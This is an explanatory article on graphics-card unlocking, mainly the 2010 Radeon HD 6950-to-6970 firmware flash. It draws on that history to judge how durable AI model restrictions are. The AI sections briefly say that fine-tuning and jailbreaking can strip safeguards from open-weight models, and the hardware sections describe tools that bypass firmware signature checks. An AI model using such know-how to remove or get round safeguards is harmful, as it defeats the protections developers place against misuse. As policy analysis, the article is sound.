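# Unlocked graphics cards as a precedent for restrictions on AI models

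## How one chip or one model becomes two products

A graphics card is the part of a computer that calculates the images on the screen. Its main chip contains hundreds or thousands of shaders, small processing units that work side by side. Companies that design these chips, such as AMD and Nvidia, often sell one design as several products at different prices, with some shaders switched off in the cheaper ones. Buyers have occasionally found ways to switch them back on. In the best-known case, owners of AMD's Radeon HD 6950, a card from 2010, turned it into the more expensive HD 6970 by installing the HD 6970's built-in software on it.

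Developers of AI models also restrict what their products can do, usually to prevent misuse rather than to charge customers different prices. They may train a model to decline certain requests, or offer one model with two sets of safeguards, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. The graphics-card cases are older and most of their outcomes are known, so they may help predict which AI restrictions will hold. How much they help depends on why the maker imposed a restriction and, much more, on where the maker put it.

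### Why a maker switches off working parts

A factory makes many chips at once on a silicon disc called a wafer, then saws the wafer into dies, each of which carries one chip's circuits. A wafer costs thousands of dollars and is never perfect. According to the technology site TechSpot, 5 to 25 percent of it goes straight to scrap because the dies at the rim are incomplete. Many of the other dies work except for one section. Makers therefore test the dies, sort them by which sections work, how fast they run and how much heat they give off, and sell the weaker ones as lower models. This sorting is called binning. In TechSpot's example, an Intel die with ten processor cores has two bad cores and a dead graphics section, so Intel switches those off and sells the chip as an eight-core model without graphics. Intel used that one die design in 19 desktop products.

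When orders for the cheaper card exceed the supply of flawed dies, makers switch off sections of good dies too, as TechSpot also explains. Most of what can be unlocked is on these good dies, since binning switches off parts that are broken. The buyer cannot tell from the box whether the die inside is good or flawed.

In *AMD RDNA 4 Radeon 9000 Series GPU*, AMD engineers Pomianowski and Pappu (2025) list three gaming cards from one design: the RX 9070 XT with 64 compute units (blocks of shaders), the RX 9070 with 56 and the RX 9070 GRE with 48. On their slide, they use the word "harvest", trade slang for salvaging a chip by switching off some of its units, and add that market requirements dictate the configuration.

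Economists use the term "damaged good" for a product that its maker has deliberately made worse. Deneckere and McAfee argued in *Damaged Goods* (1996) that manufacturers do this to charge buyers different prices according to what each is willing to pay, a practice called price discrimination. One of the standard examples is Intel's 486SX processor of 1991. Intel made it by taking its flagship at the time, the 486DX, and disabling the coprocessor, the section that speeds up arithmetic on fractions.

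Intel may have made the 486SX by disabling coprocessors that mostly worked. A commenter on the OS/2 Museum's *Lies, Damn Lies, and Wikipedia*, a computer historian's blog post, claims to have been Intel's product engineer for the first two versions of the SX. The commenter wrote that a bond wire (a hair-thin wire between a die and its package) disabled the coprocessor, and that Intel never tested whether the coprocessor worked. By this account, few chips were faulty, and Intel wanted a cheap product to sell against AMD without lowering the price of the DX. Intel has never confirmed this, but it explains the chip's timing better than the long-standing rumour that the SX was a case of binning, in which Intel sold chips with faulty coprocessors as SXs. *Lies, Damn Lies, and Wikipedia* points out that the DX had shipped in volume since late 1989, so the months that should have produced the most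 faulty chips passed before the SX was on sale.

A company can earn more by making some of its output worse. The following invented example is based on the two-buyer model in *Damaged Durable Goods* (Hahn, 2002). Both the full and reduced versions of a card cost $100 to make. Forty enthusiasts would each pay up to $400 for the full card and $250 for the reduced one. Sixty casual players, who hardly notice the difference, would each pay up to $210 for the full card and $200 for the reduced one.

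| What the seller offers | Price | Who buys | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full card only | $400 | 40 enthusiasts | $12,000 |
| Full card only | $210 | all 100 | $11,000 |
| Full and reduced cards | $350 and $200 | 40 enthusiasts and 60 casual players | $16,000 |

The full card has to drop to $350 in the last row because enthusiasts could otherwise gain more by buying the reduced card, which is worth $250 to them and sells for $200. Even so, the seller makes $4,000 more than with the best single price. No buyer is worse off than when the only card cost $400, because enthusiasts save $50 and casual players now get a card. Deneckere and McAfee's more surprising result was that damaging a product can leave the seller and every type of buyer better off.

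It does not always pay, though. Suppose the reduced card were worth exactly half as much as the full one to everybody, $200 to enthusiasts and $105 to casual players. The best pair of prices would then be $305 and $105, and profit would fall to $8,500. McAfee (2007), in *Pricing Damaged Goods*, worked out the general condition. Write v for what a buyer would pay for the full product, λ(v) for what the same buyer would pay for the reduced one, and c for the cost of making either. Selling both versions pays if the ratio

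(λ(v) − c) / (v − c)

falls as v rises, around the price that a monopolist would charge for the full product alone. In the table's example the ratio is 0.91 for casual players and 0.5 for enthusiasts, so it falls. With the half-value card it rises, from 0.05 to 0.33. In plain terms, the seller has to take away something that the keenest buyers want and the others barely use.

Some real products probably fail this test. In his lecture notes *Pricing*, McAfee (2006) doubts that Sony gained from its 60-minute minidisc, which was identical to the 74-minute one except for software instructions that blocked part of the disc. Most people presumably valued a disc by its recording time. A graphics card with an eighth of its shaders disabled could fail for the same reason if buyers valued cards strictly by speed. The better explanation for the cheaper model would then be that it lets the manufacturer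 sell flawed chips that would otherwise go to waste.

Hahn is also less optimistic than Deneckere and McAfee about damaged versions of goods that last for years, as graphics cards do. Once the most eager buyers have paid, the seller of a durable product has an incentive to cut the price, and buyers who expect this will wait. Selling casual buyers a reduced version early can remove the reason for a later cut. In Hahn's model, this makes damaged goods profitable more often but also harmful more often, because some people who would have waited and bought the full version buy the reduced one instead.

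Either way, the scheme works only if few buyers unlock the reduced version. If every enthusiast in the example could unlock the $200 card, all 100 buyers would buy it and profit would drop to $10,000, less than the seller would have made by never offering it. A maker that expects many buyers to unlock the reduced version therefore has a reason to pay for a better lock, but it loses very little if only a handful of hobbyists do.

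### Where the restriction sits on a card

The most durable place to put a restriction is in the silicon. After testing a die, the maker can burn through tiny links called fuses or cut a connection with a laser. Either method creates a fuse lock, a permanent physical change that no software on the card can undo. In *AMD Radeon HD 6950 to HD 6970 Mod*, on the hardware site TechPowerUp, W1zzard (2010) wrote that AMD usually used fuses to set the number of shaders on the cards it sold, and that the fuses were irreversible as far as anyone there knew.

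AMD could also switch off further shaders in the firmware, which is software stored on the card that configures the chip when it starts. A graphics card's firmware is also called the video BIOS. According to W1zzard, AMD mostly used this method for engineering samples and for cards it lent to reviewers. A firmware setting is convenient for the maker because it takes no physical work and can be changed later, but the owner can change it too. People install ordinary updates by flashing, which means overwriting a device's firmware with another version, and the same process can remove a restriction that exists only in the firmware.

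Makers can use signed firmware to block modified versions. The maker uses a secret key to compute a cryptographic signature for each official version, and the chip checks the signature before it runs the firmware. People without the key can still modify the firmware, but they can't produce a valid signature, so the chip won't run the modified version.

A maker can also put a restriction in the driver, the program on the user's computer through which the operating system sends work to the card. The driver can identify the card's model and withhold a feature or slow down a particular task. The maker has little control over this kind of restriction, because the driver runs on the buyer's own computer, where the buyer can go back to an older version or alter the current one. Makers sometimes combine a driver check with one in the firmware, so that changing only one of them doesn't remove the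 restriction.

### Where the restriction sits in a model

A trained AI model is mostly a very large file of numbers called weights. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe* defines weights as the parameters that determine how a model behaves. Training starts with more or less random numbers and adjusts them, using an enormous amount of text or other data, until the model's output is close to what the developer wants. Fine-tuning trains the finished model further on a much smaller set of data, to give it a new skill or change its manner.

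A developer's control over a model depends on who holds the weights. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, and users send it requests without ever holding the weights. *Guardrails Under Test*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy at West Point, bases its definitions on the developer's control, which for a hosted model includes the ability to change it, limit it or take it offline at any time, and to watch how each customer uses it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run, alter and pass on, given enough computing power. Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which may add its own filters, but those filters apply only to people who use the model through that company.

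A developer can restrict either kind of model before training through data filtering, which means leaving chosen material out of the training data. This resembles designing a chip without the unwanted section, although a model may still learn part of the missing subject from the remaining data.

Other restrictions are built into the weights. Refusal training teaches a finished model to decline certain requests, such as a request for help with a weapon, but may leave the model's knowledge intact. Unlearning is further training meant to remove the knowledge or skill itself. Unlike fuses, both restrictions consist of the same kind of numbers as the model's abilities and are stored in the same file, so anyone who has the file can retrain the model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight models, warns that fine-tuning can bypass their built-in safeguards, as can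 jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that the model answers anyway. Researchers call the amount of retraining or editing of the weights that a safeguard can survive its tamper resistance.

The remaining place for a restriction is around the model, on the provider's servers. The provider can check who the customer is and run a classifier, a separate AI system that screens requests and answers for signs of misuse. The same weights can then serve the public through a strict classifier and approved customers through a looser one. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, lists content filters and control over access as advantages of keeping weights closed. It warns that safeguards on open-weight models can be removed quickly and cheaply.

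### Four questions about undoing a restriction

A restricted product may still contain the missing ability, or the maker may have removed it. The early 486SX had a coprocessor on the die, whether or not it worked. From about late 1992, Intel made the SX with a visibly smaller die that had no coprocessor, so no change to wiring or software could restore it. This is harder to judge with a model, because nobody can look at the weights and see that a skill has been removed. A model that declines a request and a model that cannot fulfil it may also give similar answers.

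A manufacturer can keep control of a restriction on hardware it has sold. The University of Groningen's *Damaged goods* (2017) describes a Tesla sold with a 60 kilowatt-hour battery that was really the 75 kilowatt-hour one, limited by software. When owners in Florida had to evacuate, Tesla remotely lifted the limit and gave their cars the full capacity. The owners had the whole battery all along, but Tesla controlled how much of it they could use. A provider that hosts an AI model also controls the restriction, but it keeps the model itself as well.

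Changing the part that enforces a restriction may require a secret key or someone's permission. A graphics card's owner has physical access to the firmware chip but can't run modified firmware if the main chip accepts only signed files. An approved customer of a hosted model depends on the provider's consent, which the provider can withdraw. Ordinary open weights have no equivalent of a signature check, so any altered copy will run.

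Restrictions differ in how hard they are to remove and in whether others can copy the result. McAfee describes a Sharp DVD player, the DV740U, that could play European discs although Sharp sold it as a model that could not. The only obstacle was a plastic cover on the remote control that hid the button. Cutting a hole in the cover cost almost nothing, but every owner had to cut their own. Similarly, the firmware file used to unlock a graphics card is free to copy, but each person still needs a card with working shaders to install it on. With an AI model, the altered weights are themselves the finished product. One person or group may need a good deal of money and skill to remove a restriction, but everybody else can then download the result, and nobody can recall it.

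## The Radeon HD 6950 and HD 6970, 2010

AMD released the two cards in mid-December 2010, both using a die it called Cayman. AnandTech's *AMD's Radeon HD 6970 & Radeon HD 6950*, a launch review, lists 1,536 shaders at 880 MHz for the HD 6970 and 1,408 at 800 MHz for the HD 6950. The HD 6950's memory was about 9 percent slower. The gaming site WSGF gives list prices of $369 for the HD 6970 and $299 for the HD 6950.

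Multiplying shaders by clock speed gives the HD 6970 a theoretical lead of 20 percent. A little under half of that comes from the extra shaders and the rest from the faster clock. Owners could already overclock their cards, using ordinary software to raise the clock speed somewhat. They had no known way to enable the other 128 shaders until 26 December, when W1zzard's article appeared on TechPowerUp.

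### Why the other card's firmware worked

W1zzard found that AMD had locked shaders in the firmware of the first HD 6950s sold in shops, a method it usually used only on samples. The fuses had apparently left all 1,536 shaders available, and only a setting in the HD 6950's firmware disabled the last 128. The HD 6970's firmware has no such setting, so a chip that started up with that firmware used every shader the fuses allowed.

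Users unlocked the HD 6950 with genuine HD 6970 firmware, so nobody had to write or alter any code. A signature check would have accepted the file unless it also checked the card's model. The same file worked on many brands' cards, because the HD 6950s then on sale were all the same card with different stickers.

TechPowerUp's *AMD Radeon HD 6950 Can be Unlocked to HD 6970* (2010), the news item that accompanied the article, describes the first three tests. The site tested an AMD engineering sample, a review sample from the card maker HIS and an ASUS card from a shop, and all three ran at HD 6970 speeds. The ASUS card was the important one because a firmware lock on the two samples alone would not have been unusual.

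AMD never explained why it used the weaker lock. Shortly before the launch, Demerjian, of the site SemiAccurate, reported that AMD had cut supplies of the HD 6950 and raised those of the HD 6970, possibly by nearly as much. He added that the cut was rumoured to be due to a last-minute firmware change, and hinted that the supply figures were related to how many dies were coming out well. If more dies than expected worked fully, AMD may have had to turn good ones into HD 6950s at short notice, which is quickest to do with a firmware setting, but this is a guess. One reader of TechPowerUp's news item suggested that such a conversion had delayed the launch, and another replied that AMD could change the setting in about three mouse clicks.

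### Why a failed attempt cost little

Flashing is normally risky because it can leave a card unable to start. Both of these cards, however, carried two copies of the firmware and a small switch for choosing between them. Angelini explained in *Radeon HD 6970 And 6950 Review* that AMD had locked one copy and left the other open to modification. An owner whose new firmware failed could start the card from the locked copy and restore the original. Weatherstone (2011) wrote in *HD6950*, a guide on the review site Vortez, that the whole change took no more than five minutes.

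The switch made some people suspicious. Mannick (2010), in *HIS AMD Radeon HD 6950 2GB Review*, called it "almost too convenient" and wondered why AMD hadn't cut the shaders off with a laser. W1zzard disagreed, saying that the second copy only made recovery easier and was no evidence that AMD had planned for unlocking. In a statement published by the German site TweakPC, AMD said the switch let owners try new firmware when it became available. It also said that it did not endorse using unsupported firmware on the HD 6950, and that its warranty would not cover a card that failed as a result.

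The main drawback was therefore losing the warranty. If a buyer valued the faster card at the full $70 difference and risked losing a $300 card, the attempt would still pay on average as long as fewer than about one in five attempts destroyed the card.

### What 696 reports can show

W1zzard's article ends with a table of results by card maker, which he updated until 28 March 2011. Its rows add up to 696 cards. Of these, 672 (96.6 percent) unlocked and worked properly, 23 unlocked but showed rendering errors (faults in the picture), and one did not unlock.

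| Card maker | Cards | Worked fully | Rendering errors | Did not unlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sapphire | 242 | 230 | 12 | 0 |
| XFX | 146 | 143 | 3 | 0 |
| PowerColor | 76 | 73 | 3 | 0 |
| HIS | 71 | 70 | 1 | 0 |
| Gigabyte | 48 | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| ASUS | 40 | 39 | 1 | 0 |
| Six others | 73 | 69 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 696 | 672 | 23 | 1 |

TechPowerUp did not test most of these cards. When a reader asked in 2012 where the numbers came from, a member of the site's forum replied that they came from posts in the original discussion and probably from private messages (*How to enable additional shaders on Radeon HD 6950*).

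Self-selected reports like these are good evidence that unlocking was possible and common. Hundreds of owners with cards from a dozen brands are unlikely to have been mistaken about 128 extra shaders, which a free program could count. The reports are much weaker evidence for an exact success rate. People may be keener to post good news or to complain about trouble, and nobody knows which effect was larger. A card that developed faults a month after its owner reported success would also stay in the table as a success unless somebody corrected the entry. The table covers only cards sold in roughly the first three months.

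Open polls were also vulnerable to false votes. In MrK6's AnandTech forum thread, *6950->6970 Flash Success Rates*, one member complained that people who did not own an HD 6950 had been voting in earlier polls for fun and claiming damage. MrK6 made the new poll's votes public so that others could check them, and called TechPowerUp's figures the only solid results yet.

Even allowing generously for bias, the table suggests that most early HD 6950s had fully working dies, which AMD was selling as the cheaper model. Some of the 23 cards with errors may also have had working shaders, because the HD 6970's firmware raised the clock speeds and voltage, and a sound chip can fail at a higher speed.

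### The limits that stayed in place

An unlocked HD 6950 did not fully match an HD 6970 under heavy load. W1zzard ran FurMark, a program that loads a graphics card as heavily as possible, on an unlocked card set to the HD 6970's clock speeds. The card drew 202 watts and slowed down sooner than a real HD 6970. PowerTune, AMD's system for keeping a card below a set power limit, caused the slowdown. WSGF lists the limits as 200 watts for the HD 6950 and 250 for the HD 6970, so the new firmware had evidently left the lower limit in force.

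AMD's control software let owners raise the power limit by up to 20 percent. With the slider at its maximum, the HD 6950 drew 252 watts and ran considerably faster in FurMark. That was 27 watts more than its power connections are specified to supply, which is 75 watts from the computer's slot and 75 from each of two six-pin cables. The HD 6970 can draw more because it has an eight-pin connector in place of one six-pin connector. W1zzard expected no harm from exceeding the specification by 12 percent, because makers build in a margin, but this was his judgement and he had not run a long test.

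scooper22, a member of TechPowerUp's forum, compiled a list of the other differences that remained. The two boards had different power connectors and some different components, and their memory chips were not the same. An unlocked card also kept the HD 6950's device ID, the number by which a driver recognises the model. scooper22 worried that a driver might detect flashed cards and refuse to start them. AMD could in principle have written a driver that looked for an HD 6950 with too many shaders, but when an owner asked in 2012 whether driver updates still worked after unlocking, another forum member said yes.

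Several limits held the HD 6950 back, and the firmware file changed only some of them, so its value depended on which limits an owner cared about. In W1zzard's tests, an unlocked card at HD 6970 clock speeds performed as well as an actual HD 6970. Some owners who compared the shaders alone were less impressed. One put the gain at 5 percent and another called it marginal, which is about what one would expect when the theoretical maximum is 9 percent.

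### Memory faults and a narrower change

W1zzard's article said any HD 6970 firmware would work on any HD 6950 of AMD's standard design. Within weeks, some owners were reporting coloured specks and other faults on the screen. According to a post copied into *AMD 10.12 vs 11.1 vs 11.1a tested ... interesting read*, another thread on AnandTech's forum, more than 20 people said the faults had begun a few days after flashing and continued after they restored the original firmware. If they were right, the damage was permanent.

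The most likely cause was the memory. According to scooper22's list, the HD 6950's memory chips were rated for 5,000 MHz and the HD 6970's for 6,000 MHz. The HD 6970's firmware ran the memory at 5,500 MHz, which was well within the rating of the HD 6970's chips but 10 percent above that of the HD 6950's. Members of AnandTech's forum added that the HD 6970 also supplied its memory with a slightly higher voltage.

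A forum member called rui0317 soon worked out how to change only the shader setting in an HD 6950's existing firmware, leaving its clock speeds, voltages and memory timings alone. The cards ran the altered firmware, so they can't have required a valid signature. Mannick updated his review to recommend the narrower change. Owners who also wanted HD 6970 speeds could raise the clocks gradually and stop when the card became unstable.

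It is unclear how many cards the full firmware damaged. In the AnandTech thread, one member pointed out that a popular game was showing similar specks on many AMD and Nvidia cards, and that people had started looking for faults they would once have missed. Another guessed that perhaps half of the 20 complaints were real, out of hundreds or thousands of flashed cards. In *What caused your flashed 6950 permanent damage?*, on TechPowerUp's forum, a member objected that nobody knew how often unmodified cards failed.

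A poll on the same forum, *ALL 6950 and 6970 Owners, What's the current status of your card?*, drew 137 votes. It recorded 5 of 53 cards with the full HD 6970 firmware as defective, compared with 2 of 50 with the shader-only change. Unmodified cards had about the same defect rate as those with the full firmware, at 3 of 34. These differences could easily be due to chance, and most owners had run their modified cards for less than a month, so the poll can't show that the shader-only change was safer. There is still good reason to think it was, because the full firmware ran the memory above its rating, which could plausibly damage it. Some of the reports of damage are probably true.

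### A card sold already unlocked

PowerColor, which builds and sells cards with AMD's chips, turned the unlock into a product in less than four weeks. Its press release of 20 January 2011, reposted by Apoptosis (2011) in *POWERCOLOR PCS++ HD6950 Has Dual BIOS Settings*, advertised an HD 6950 whose buyers could unlock the shaders themselves with the firmware switch. The switch changed the card from an ordinary HD 6950 to one with all 1,536 shaders running at 880 MHz.

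TechPowerUp's *PowerColor HD 6950 PCS++ 2 GB Review* lists the card at $305, $15 more than a standard HD 6950 and $65 less than an HD 6970. The extra $15 also bought PowerColor's own cooler and circuit board. In both switch positions the memory ran at the HD 6950's normal speed, so the card avoided the setting that owners blamed for damage. Mason's *PowerColor announces amped up AMD Radeon HD 6950 PCS++* (2011) notes that it still had two six-pin power connectors.

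Fudzilla, a hardware news site, had heard from readers that only some of PowerColor's other HD 6950s would unlock, and thought the company might be doing its own binning, picking out chips that would unlock for this model. If so, buyers paid the $15 to be certain that their card would unlock.

AMD may not have lost much from the unlock. A buyer who chose an HD 6950 over an HD 6970 cost AMD and its partners at most about $70 at retail prices. But KitGuru's *Powercolor HD6950 PCS++ 2GB Review* says sales of the HD 6950, already strong, rose further once enthusiasts learned about the unlock, and some of those buyers might otherwise have bought an Nvidia card. Angelini thought most people would never flash a graphics card. AMD therefore had only a modest reason to pay for a better lock.

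### The cards that no longer unlocked

Within days, on 31 December, TechPowerUp's *AMD Revising Radeon HD 6900 Series PCB* (2010) reported that AMD was redesigning the circuit board to use cheaper power components, and that this could also give AMD a chance to stop the unlocking. The site attributed the idea to its source, the Finnish site Plaza.fl, and AMD did not confirm it. To stop the unlocking, AMD would still have had to blow the fuses on the chip or protect the firmware, because a new board would not disable any shaders on its own.

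Later cards proved harder to unlock. The owner who started the thread *XFX HD 6950 Unlock Failed* had a card with an empty space where the firmware switch should have been. After the owner flashed the card, the computer would not start, and getting the card working again took a second graphics card and a good deal of improvisation. XFX's support staff had told another customer that HD 6970 firmware would damage later versions of the card. The first owner's card survived, so the warning was at least exaggerated, but without the switch a failed attempt was no longer easy to reverse.

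In July 2011, jijoslin (2011) asked on the Tom's Guide forum whether the unlock still worked. Another user replied that it did for some people and not for others, and that there seemed to be "steps taken to prevent it". In September, elgrandeburro's *Successfully Unlocked* reported success with a Sapphire model that most other owners had apparently failed to unlock.

These failures had different causes. Some owners could not write new firmware to the card. Others flashed it without error and still had 1,408 shaders, which is what a fuse lock would produce. One owner on TechPowerUp's forum had two HD 6950s with the same firmware and almost the same manufacturing date, and only one of them unlocked. But in 2012 two owners of Sapphire cards found all 1,536 shaders enabled in one position of the switch before they had flashed anything. AMD and its partners evidently did not apply one policy to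 every card.

There is no firm evidence that AMD changed the HD 6950 to stop people unlocking it. The closest thing to an official comment on AMD's locks concerns a different card with a different die, the Radeon HD 6790 of April 2011. Softpedia (2011) quotes an AMD product manager as saying that this card's disabled units were "fused off" and that unlocking should not be possible. But AMD normally used fuses. If it began using them on the HD 6950 too, it may have been reacting to the unlock, or it may have returned to its usual method after the rush of the launch.

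If fuses explain the later failures, AMD disabled the same 128 shaders on the same die first in firmware and then in fuses within about a year, and a free file defeated only the firmware restriction. That would be unusually direct evidence that where a restriction is placed matters more than what it restricts. Nobody appears to have examined the later chips to confirm this, and nobody compiled a second table, so the odds of unlocking an HD 6950 bought in late 2011 are unknown.

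## Other graphics cards and the makers' countermeasures, 2002 to 2025

Eight years before the HD 6950, hobbyists were unlocking cards from ATI, the Canadian company that AMD bought in 2006. Over the next two decades the makers moved most of their locks to places where owners could not change them, though unevenly and sometimes for reasons that had little to do with unlocking.

### The Radeon 9500

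ATI released the Radeon 9500 in late 2002 with the same chip as the Radeon 9700, which cost almost $100 more, according to Hardware Secrets' *Transforming a Radeon 9500 into a Radeon 9700*. Graphics chips of the time calculated the colour of each pixel in chains of circuits called pipelines. The chip had eight, but the 9500 used only four. The Russian site Overclockers.ru found that a small resistor on the chip's package disabled the other four.

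Early unlockers had to alter the card by hand, with solder or conductive glue, or change its firmware, but a modified driver made both unnecessary. Neowin's *Turn your Radeon 9500 into 9700 using software* explained that ATI's driver identified the model by an ID number, so altering the driver to use a different ID would switch on all eight pipelines. By 13 January 2003, when Hardware-Mag's *Mehr aus einer Radeon 9500 machen* appeared, the free tuning program RivaTuner had a patch that did the same. Hardware-Mag said that changing the driver would neither void the warranty nor damage the card.

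The patch's effect depended on the card's circuit board. Some 9500s had a 256-bit connection between the chip and its memory, and the patch made these equivalent to a 9700 Pro. Others had a 128-bit connection, with half as many data wires. The patch restored the missing half of their pipelines but could not add wires, so Guru3D's *SoftRadeon 9x00 (R9500 into 9x00) information* lists the result as a Radeon 9500 Pro, an intermediate model with eight pipelines and a 128-bit connection.

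Some pipelines were also faulty, and Neowin warned that not every card would work. W1zzard (2004), in *ATI 9500NP / 9800SE Hardmod*, advised owners to try the modified driver before touching the resistor. If the picture showed faults when using that driver, it would show them after the hardware change too. Owners therefore had a free and reversible way to test whether their die was flawed.

A card maker may have encouraged people to unlock the 9500. In TechPowerUp's undated interview *Alex 'Unwinder' / RivaTuner Review*, Alex, RivaTuner's Russian developer, said that one of the companies building cards with ATI's chips contacted him in January 2003, apparently afraid to sell the 9500 because buyers could turn it into a 9700. He started work on an unlock immediately. Looking back, he said, "I guess it was a planned leak for them, aimed to boost sales". W1zzard, working alone in Germany, finished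 a modified driver first, and Alex was furious because he thought one of his testers had leaked his work.

This is one man's recollection, and the motive is his guess. Still, a company that feared unlocking would have had little reason to discuss it with the developer of a tuning program. Card makers also compete with each other using the same chips, so one could gain from a popular cheap card even if ATI lost sales of the 9700. PowerColor's HD 6950 with a built-in unlock made commercial sense for the same reason.

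### The GeForce 6800 and the turn to laser cuts

In 2004, users could also unlock an Nvidia card, the GeForce 6800. It had the same chip as the more expensive 6800 GT and 6800 Ultra, but Nvidia had switched off four of its 16 pixel pipelines and one of its six vertex units, which work out where the corners of shapes belong on the screen. TweakPC's *RivaTuner 2.0 Release Candidate 15.1* announced a version of RivaTuner that could turn the pipelines and the vertex unit back on. The release notes include patches against protection in five versions of Nvidia's driver, so Nvidia had evidently tried to block the program in those versions, and Alex patched each new driver in response.

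TechSpot's *How to unlock your GeForce 6800* summarises tests by another site, FiringSquad, in which the unlocked card ran every application faster and became hardly any hotter. Only cards for the older AGP slot could be unlocked. Cards for its successor, PCI Express, stayed at 12 pipelines, probably because Nvidia used a different die, which may have had no extra pipelines to unlock. Guru3D's *GeForce 6800 GS 256 MB (AGP)* (2005) reports that Nvidia also used a different die for the later 6800 GS.

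Guru3D also tried to unlock the AGP version of the 6800 GS, which still used the old die. The disabled units came on after a restart, but the group of four pipelines was faulty and corrupted the picture. The site had warned readers to expect this, since Nvidia usually disabled those units because they had failed its tests. It recommended trying anyway because a failed attempt did no harm.

W1zzard (2004), in *X800/X850 Pro VIVO to XT PE Bios Mod*, explains that ATI's X800 Pro used 12 of its chip's 16 pipelines. ATI disabled the other four with a laser cut, instead of the resistor it had used on the 9500's generation of chips. It left the cut out of the X800 Pro VIVO, a version that could also record video and was locked only by a firmware setting. ATI's flashing program preserved that setting even when the owner installed the faster model's firmware, so hobbyists modified the program.

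Some of the laser cuts may have been reversible. Danger Manfred, a member of the retro-computing forum Vogons, had read that owners of early X800 cards reconnected the cut by hand, using a magnifying glass and a conductive-ink pen. He had not managed to do this himself because the photographs showing the cut's location had disappeared from the internet. On later chips, the makers put the fuses inside the die, where a pen can't reach them.

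ATI's partners went on selling cards with weaker locks. *X800 GTO and GTO² to X850 XT Mod* (W1zzard, 2010), a guide with updates going back to 2005, describes Sapphire's X800 GTO². Only firmware limited this card to 12 pipelines, and the success rate for unlocking it was 100 percent because nobody had yet found one with a defective pipeline. Most ordinary X800 GTOs had a different fuse setting, and flashing their firmware changed nothing. Another partner, Connect3D, also sold cards that could be unlocked until about December 2005, when the supply ran out.

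In January 2006, owners began to find all 16 pipelines already enabled on new GTO² cards. Sapphire told W1zzard's readers that ATI had relaxed its rules and now let it sell the card that way. So only ATI's rules had kept working pipelines switched off, and at least one partner was happy to sell cards on which buyers could get around those rules. This makes Alex's story about the Radeon 9500 easier to believe.

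Alex thought that unlocking peaked with the GeForce 6800. He said that ATI and Nvidia lost money from it and would "never make the same mistake twice". Unlocking did become less common, but AMD, which had bought ATI, repeated the mistake with the HD 6950 and again a few years later.

### AMD's mixed locks, 2013 to 2015

By then AMD was grouping its shaders into compute units of 64. In 2015 tx12, a member of the Overclock.net forum, released CUINFO, a program that showed which compute units AMD had disabled on a card and whether a laser cut or the firmware had disabled them. btarunr's *Some AMD GCN GPU Disabled Stream Processors Unlockable via Software* reported successful unlocks on cards with three different dies. The models included the R9 285, the R9 390 and the R9 Fury. Commenters recalled unlocking the R9 290 as well, and one said owners had been trying since late 2013.

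btarunr called the process a lottery. AMD had cut some units with a laser and switched off others in firmware, some units were truly damaged, and nothing on the outside of a card showed which kind it had. One forum member wrote that a few Fury owners had recovered four of their eight missing compute units. Another had looked through the Overclock.net discussion and thought the success rate was not very high. Nobody seems to have compiled a count like W1zzard's table for the HD 6950.

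Someone replying to btarunr's report suggested why AMD would use two locks on one chip. AMD could cut the damaged units with a laser, then switch off good ones in firmware until every card had the same number of working units. A Fury with four bad units would have those four cut and four good ones switched off, so unlocking it would restore only half of the disabled units. AMD did not confirm this, but it explains the partial unlocks better than a single lock would.

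CUINFO also let an owner whose unlock had failed check whether a laser cut or something else was the cause on that card. Nobody had established this for the later HD 6950s.

### How signed firmware works

Nvidia's next lock was mainly a response to fraud. Around 2010, sellers were loading cheap cards with the wrong firmware and passing them off as expensive ones. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's GeForce GPU BIOS Signature Lock Finally Defeated By New Modding Tools* reports that Nvidia therefore began requiring signed firmware with the GeForce 900 series in 2014, and that the great majority of fakes then disappeared.

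The Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* describes how the check works on the RTX 30 series and earlier designs. Each chip contains several small processors called Falcons, which handle security, start-up and power. When the card starts, the following happens:

1. The driver takes the first piece of firmware from the card's video BIOS and has a Falcon load it.
2. The Falcon's boot ROM checks the signature on that firmware. The boot ROM is a small program that Nvidia builds into the silicon, so neither an owner nor a new driver can alter it.
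3. If the signature is valid, the firmware runs with access to almost everything on the chip. It then checks the signatures on the remaining firmware before loading it onto the other Falcons.

The check in step 3 detects an attacker's changes to the later firmware, and step 2 detects changes to the firmware that performs that check. *FWSEC (Firmware Security)*, in the Linux kernel documentation, adds that verification is repeated after every reset. Some of this description comes from Nvidia, because one of its engineers submitted the text on FWSEC (Fernandes, 2025, *nova-core*).

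Nvidia has since shortened the chain of firmware checks. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the process on two newer generations, Hopper and Blackwell. A dedicated security processor starts from its own read-only code as soon as the chip has power. It finishes checking itself before the computer's driver loads, and no other firmware runs until the processor has verified the next link in the chain.

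The scheme had harmful side effects. According to HotHardware, it ended serious overclocking through modified firmware. It also left Nouveau, a free Linux driver for Nvidia cards written by volunteers, with poor support for anything newer than the GeForce 700 series, because the volunteers could no longer supply their own firmware.

A signature check would accept genuine firmware from a more expensive model, so Nvidia's flashing program also compared the file with the card and would not install it if the two did not match.

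### What the August 2023 tools defeated

TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA BIOS Signature Lock Broken, vBIOS Modding and Crossflash Enabled* (21 August 2023) announced two free programs, OMGVflash and NVflashk, whose developers had worked independently. According to the article, both let owners install almost any Nvidia firmware on almost any GeForce card. They also bypassed the signature check on cards up to the RTX 20 series, so owners could edit the firmware as well as replace it.

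A reader of the technology news site OSnews objected that the headline was wrong because the new programs skipped only the checks in Nvidia's flashing program. The reader said the chip still checked the firmware's signature at startup, so edited firmware would fail. The reader also quoted NVflashk's developer, who doubted that the program could install modified firmware yet.

| Cards | Genuine firmware from another card | Edited firmware |
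|---|---|---|
| GeForce 900 and 10 series | Yes | Reported, but disputed |
| RTX 20 series | Yes | Reported as full or partial, but disputed |
| RTX 30 and 40 series | Yes | No |

The entry "partial" comes from a since-deleted account, evidently that of OMGVflash's author, in the forum discussion of *NVIDIA BIOS Signature Lock Broken, vBIOS Modding and Crossflash Enabled*. The poster claimed full access for the GeForce 10 series and older, "half access" for the RTX 20 series, and only signed firmware for anything newer. The poster also told several people that whether their firmware ran would depend on the chip, not the flashing program.

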